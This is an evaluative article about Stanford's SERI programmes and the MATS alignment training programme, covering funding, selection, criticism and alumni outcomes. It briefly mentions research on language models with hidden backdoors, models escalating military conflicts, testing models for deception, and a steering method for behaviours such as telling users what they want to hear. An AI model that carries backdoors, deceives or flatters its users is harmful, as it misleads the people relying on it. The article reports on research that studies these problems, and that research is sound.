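AI appears more often in SERI's recent research than in its 2023 proceedings. The Luby Lab's *Existential Risks* page, which covers Luby's partnership with SERI, lists 11 publications from 2024, and six have AI or language models in their titles. These include studies of whether language models would escalate military conflicts and how to edit models that contain hidden backdoors. None of the three publications from 2025 has AI in its title. The list is a selection and includes some of the lab's other work, such as a study of flooding and adolescent mental health in Bangladesh, so it is only a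 rough guide to SERI's priorities.

### Did the programmes change what students did?

No published survey of SERI's former students or fellows shows whether SERI led them to work on existential risk, and there is no follow-up of their careers. Nearly all the available numbers measure activity, such as enrolments, applications and symposium seats. They show that many people at Stanford are interested in existential risk, but SERI may have attracted students who would have worked on it anyway.

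A few students have described how the course influenced them. Vinjai Vale told Stanford News that taking it in his first year led to his interest in both the technical and regulatory sides of AI. His account is direct evidence of an effect, but he was still an undergraduate when he gave it, and a university news article about a popular course is unlikely to feature a student who didn't benefit from it.

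*Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI* (2021), by the student who led Stanford's effective altruism group, described universities as extraordinary places for "multiplying your impact", because so many talented people there have yet to choose a career. The post's evidence of success includes the group's growth from one organiser to one of the largest effective altruism groups in the world. This is an achievement in organising, but it doesn't show what the members went on to do.

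Founders Pledge had warned that SERI's effects would be hard to measure, though a rough test would be possible. SERI could ask its fellows what they were doing three or five years later, and ask the same of applicants it had narrowly rejected. The two groups would have started with similar interests, so a large difference between their careers would be decent evidence that the fellowship mattered. With small classes of fellows, SERI would probably have to combine several years of results to learn much.

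### Criticism of the campus programmes

The most prominent criticism came in a Washington Post article that also ran in the Anchorage Daily News as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). It described wealthy technology donors recruiting students at elite universities to work on the danger of rogue AI, and gave SERI as one example. Open Philanthropy alone had spent nearly half a billion dollars developing talent for this work.

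Critics quoted in the article thought the movement was unscientific and focused on one kind of catastrophe while neglecting others. Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, complained that "the conversation is just hijacked". She and other AI ethicists argued that the movement drew attention away from existing harms, such as racist algorithms in mortgage lending and AI models that copy artists' work without paying them.

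Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that harms like algorithmic racism deserved a strong response, but that they and the larger risks both arise because AI systems don't behave as their programmers intended. He added that the larger risks had been getting too little attention because people saw them as speculative, as many had seen pandemics before COVID-19. The second argument is better, because a company that trains a model on artists' work without paying them usually means to do so, and making AI follow its developers' intentions would not help those artists.

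The complaint about focusing on a single catastrophe applies more to the student AI clubs than to SERI. Three of the four threats in SERI's course are unrelated to AI, as are most of the featured projects from 2021 and most of the 2023 conference papers. Some of the article's most striking details also concern other programmes. For example, the fellowship that paid undergraduates up to $80,000 a year was Open Philanthropy's scheme for leaders of student groups.

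Stanford AI Alignment, a student group founded in 2022, was closer to SERI, which sponsored an AI safety club on campus. The group's founder, Gabriel Mukobi, planned to "funnel" the most promising students towards careers in the field. He wrote that, to protect its reputation, the group would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". About 100 students had completed its discussion courses by mid-2023. Mukobi said he understood why some people found the movement cultish. The plan to avoid targeted outreach to sceptical professors makes that worry more reasonable, since they are best placed to tell students where an argument is weak.

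Edwards, though SERI's co-director, had a related concern. He noticed that writers on AI safety often posted their work on online forums and revised it in response to comments, without review by outside experts. He called the result "a kind of alternate universe" that left academics out. He also dismissed the idea that AI could take over enough computers to end humanity, and expected people to remain "in the loop" for another 20 or 30 years.

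Luby was more worried about AI and had rearranged his lectures to help students see the danger as imminent. He said nobody needed to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to have genuine concerns. Edwards still thought climate change was the bigger threat, but after the rapid release of new models following ChatGPT, he had come to think Stanford should make room for AI safety. He said a forthcoming computer science class on alignment would be "a regular Stanford class", taught by a new postdoctoral fellow rather than by students or outside experts.

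## The AI alignment training programme that began at SERI

MATS, an AI alignment training programme, was SERI's largest project by funding, though SERI no longer runs it. It started in late 2021 as a six-week trial with one mentor, became independent in 2023, and now takes around 120 people at a time. Unlike SERI's summer fellowship, it was specifically for people who wanted to try alignment research as a career.

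The first mentor was Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who later led a team at Anthropic. The organisers asked discussion leaders on AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, to suggest promising participants, then interviewed the people suggested. Participants were paid for ten hours a week to work through Hubinger's reading list. Each then explained and extended an existing piece of alignment research, usually a forum post. Hubinger used the results to decide who would go on to two months of original research.

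The organisers wanted to fill a gap between finishing a reading group and getting a job in the field. At first they concentrated on alignment theory, by which they meant reasoning from first principles instead of running experiments. But by summer 2023, about a third of final projects involved demonstrations or tests of what AI models do, and a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model computes its answers.

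### How the 2022 cohorts worked

The second cohort, in summer 2022, had six mentors when it was announced, and each set questions for applicants. Successful applicants spent about ten hours a week for four weeks on reading and discussion, then did a two-week "research sprint" with a mentor. If the sprint went well, they moved to Berkeley for eight weeks of intensive research. Participants received $6,000 for the first two stages and $16,000 for the third, and the programme also covered their housing and office space.

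The organisers listed 17 mentors for the third cohort. Scholars trained online for six weeks from November 2022 and worked full-time in Berkeley in January and February 2023. A mentor typically spent one or two hours a week with each scholar and chose the initial direction of the research. Scholars were supposed to choose the direction themselves as they gained experience. They also attended seminars and workshops, and the best-placed scholars could continue for about two more months in Berkeley or London.

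The organisers thought mentors' time was the scarcest resource, so they preferred rejecting a strong applicant to accepting a weak one. *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* (Drew, Gil and colleagues, 2023) reports that 69 of the fourth cohort's 461 applicants entered the training phase and 60 reached the research phase. Mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 0% to 31%, and the mentor who accepted nobody had found no applicant good enough. Another mentor asked applicants to spend about ten hours working on a small open problem in interpretability.

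One reader of the summer 2022 announcement pointed out that a student who failed the research sprint would lose a summer job, which might put off good but cautious people. The reader suggested running several shorter sprints with different mentors, so that one poor match would matter less.

### What SERI supplied

SERI mainly contributed people and its name to the programme. Viktor Warlop and Oliver Zhang, who organised the early programme, had already worked on SERI's hackathons and summer research programmes. Ryan Kidd, a co-founder of MATS and now its chief executive, had done independent alignment research for SERI, according to MATS. The link to Stanford presumably helped the unknown programme attract applicants and mentors, though there is no direct evidence of this.

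The money came from outside SERI, which told applicants to the third cohort that it could not fund them itself and that the Long-Term Future Fund would pay their stipends. BERI had helped with the finances since the first trial. By late 2022 the organisers described MATS as a joint initiative of SERI and BERI, with support from Lightcone Infrastructure and the AI company Conjecture.

Conjecture provided office space and operations support in London for scholars who stayed on after Berkeley, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* (2022). AI Safety Support, another non-profit, received large grants for the third and fourth cohorts. Open Philanthropy called it a collaborator of SERI's but did not describe its work, so it is unclear how much of the administration SERI was still doing by then.

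### Open Philanthropy's grants for the first four cohorts

| Date | Cohort | Paid to | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | First | BERI | $195,000 |
| April 2022 | Second | BERI | $1,008,127 |
| October 2022 | Apparently second (London extension) | Conjecture | $457,380 |
| November 2022 | Third | BERI | $2,047,268 |
| November 2022 | Third | AI Safety Support | $1,538,000 |
| April 2023 | Third (London extension) | Conjecture | $245,000 |
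| June 2023 | Fourth | BERI | $428,942 |
| June 2023 | Fourth | AI Safety Support | $1,240,840 |

These grants total $7,160,557. BERI received just over half, AI Safety Support 39% and Conjecture 10%. Open Philanthropy's known grants for SERI's other work total about $3 million, less than half of what it spent on MATS in under two years.

For the second cohort, the table and total use the amount Open Philanthropy updated in January 2023, nine months after the award. The smaller London grant is easy to miss because Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* (2023) lists it under Conjecture, separately from the third cohort's main funding. Longterm Wiki's *Grant* entry, a copy of the funder's record checked in May 2026, shows the same amount as the table for the largest grant to AI Safety Support in 2023. The total leaves out other funders, including the Long-Term Future Fund, so the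 four cohorts cost more than $7.2 million.

### When MATS left SERI

The fourth cohort, in summer 2023, is the hardest to classify. When Open Philanthropy funded it that June, it still described MATS as a collaboration with SERI. But in their report on the cohort at the end of the year, the organisers called the programme "formerly SERI MATS". Open Philanthropy's next grants, totalling $2,641,368 in November 2023, were for a collaboration between BERI and AI Safety Support, with no mention of SERI. By June 2024, Open Philanthropy was directly funding a new organisation, MATS Research, according to its *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024).

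So the separation probably happened in the second half of 2023, or a little earlier if the June grants used an old description. Without the fourth cohort, Open Philanthropy's SERI-era funding falls to about $5.5 million. The SERI era below includes the fourth cohort because the best survey of early scholars doesn't separate it from the first three.

### What the early scholars did next

That survey is *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024), which covers the cohorts from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It had 72 respondents, or 46% of alumni, which implies that the four cohorts had about 157 alumni in total. Among those who replied:

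- 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently.
- 1.4%, or one person, was working on making AI more capable. Two more said the same in replies that arrived too late for the statistics.
- 68% had published alignment research during or after MATS. The most common type of publication was a post on the forum LessWrong.
- 54% had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews.

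The 78% working on alignment is a high share, but people who left the field had less reason to reply. The share among all alumni would be only 36% if none of the roughly 85 people who didn't respond were working on alignment, and about 90% if all of them were. The true share is probably well inside that range, but the survey can't narrow it further. "Independent research" also covers everyone from people with funded projects to people who were still looking for a job.

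Some alumni founded organisations, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Its founder, Marius Hobbhahn, told MATS that "Apollo Research would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Jesse Hoogland, of the research group Timaeus, thought that his group's research agenda would probably have come about anyway, but that MATS had brought it forward by more than a year.

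For research, a good example is the work of Nina Panickssery, whom Hubinger mentored in the summer 2023 cohort. With Hubinger, Alex Turner (another MATS mentor) and others, she developed contrastive activation addition, a method of changing how a language model behaves without retraining it. The researchers wrote pairs of texts that differed only in the final answer. One answer showed a behaviour, such as telling users what they want to hear, and the other showed its opposite. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally at a given layer, and averaged the difference over $N$ pairs:

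$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}\right)$$

Here $a_i^{+}$ and $a_i^{-}$ are the activations for the two answers in pair $i$. Adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the model generates text makes the behaviour more common, and subtracting it makes the behaviour less common. The method worked for several behaviours in Meta's Llama 2 models with little loss of general ability, and later research on steering models often uses it as a point of comparison. Panickssery later worked at Anthropic. Her project built on earlier work by Turner and others, so even in this case it's difficult to say how much was due to the programme and how much to the particular people in it.

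### Later cohorts

Most of the growth happened after MATS left SERI. The number of applicants rose from 461 in summer 2023 to 878 for the seventh cohort and 2,210 for the tenth, in summer 2026, according to *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*. The cohort roughly doubled, from 60 to 120. Support after the main programme also grew. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers 36 scholars who continued for four months after the fifth cohort. Of these, 75% published results in some form, including forum posts and code.

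A survey from the third quarter of 2025 had 123 respondents, mainly from the sixth to eighth cohorts. MATS wanted an analysis of it to help plan its autumn 2026 programme. That analysis, *Where do MATS alumni go?*, warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply and treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact. The details need even more caution, because the text doesn't always match the data. The table shows between 83% and 100% of each cohort's respondents at AI safety organisations, but the text gives the share as "50–80%+". The text also plays down the role of direct skill development, although better research or technical skills were the benefit respondents named most often (32 people, against 30 for a stronger CV and 24 for professional connections).

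Only ten respondents in the table had the fourth cohort as their latest, and the table includes no earlier cohorts. The 2025 survey therefore provides almost no information about SERI-era scholars, and its results shouldn't be counted as part of SERI's record.

### Would the scholars have succeeded anyway?

MATS is hard to judge mainly because it selects people who are already likely to do well. Someone who can make progress on an open research problem in ten hours, and wants to, has a decent chance of entering the field without help. MATS has not published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part.

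In MATS's survey of scholars from its first four cohorts, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This figure combines two quite different answers, since someone who chose "possibly" could still think the publication would most likely have happened anyway. Ten percent said MATS had sped up their publication by more than six months, 14% said by one to six months, and 8% thought it had made the work much better.

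Drew and colleagues asked the summer 2023 scholars what they would have done without MATS. Respondents could choose several answers, and 50% chose independent research, 46% independent study and 41% a job at a tech company. So for many of them, the alternative was doing something similar with less support. Of the seventeen scholars who answered an optional question about how useful their alternative would have been, nine said somewhat less useful than MATS and eight said much less useful.

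These answers are evidence that MATS helped, but people who have just spent a summer on a programme they liked may overestimate what it did for them. In the alumni survey, 30% said they would have taken part without any stipend. Some of them probably expected a lot from the training, and some were probably committed enough to have found another way into the field.

A few alumni thought MATS had set them back. One had lost time they might have spent improving as an engineer, and another came away feeling out of place in the AI safety community.

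Averages may also miss most of the programme's impact. In a reply under the LessWrong version of *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, one of the organisers thought it plausible that the top one to five scholars accounted for most of it. If so, the value of the early cohorts depends mainly on whether a few people, such as Hobbhahn, would have done comparable work without the programme. Hobbhahn's own answer is strong, and a founder is better placed than most to judge, but the most able scholars would also have had the best alternatives.

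Kidd has answered calls for better evidence by arguing that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety faster, so it can be valuable even if most of them would have got there eventually. He also objects to choosing scholars at random for an experiment, because mentors volunteer their time and want the strongest applicants, and because the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. He has said that Open Philanthropy carried out several detailed evaluations of MATS, which it did not publish.

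The objection to a randomised trial is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to comparing participants with narrowly rejected applicants, as SERI could do for its summer fellows. This would measure the effect on borderline applicants and might miss the effect on the best ones. It would still test the claim about speed, since the date of someone's first job in the field is usually easy to find.

### How much of the credit belongs to SERI

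Even a precise estimate of what MATS achieved would not show how much of it was due to SERI. Hubinger and the other mentors provided the research guidance, an outside course supplied the first candidates, and other organisations provided the money, much of the administration and the London offices. Many of these people and funders already knew each other, so someone else might have started a similar programme within a year or two.

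Still, SERI's people did start the programme. They recruited the first mentor, ran the trial and expanded it to 17 mentors in about a year, which is a real achievement for a small university initiative. It seems fair to give SERI substantial credit for the early cohorts' existence, and some for the work of the roughly 157 people who went through them. It deserves much less credit for the later cohorts, because by then a separate organisation was choosing the scholars, raising the money and running the programme.
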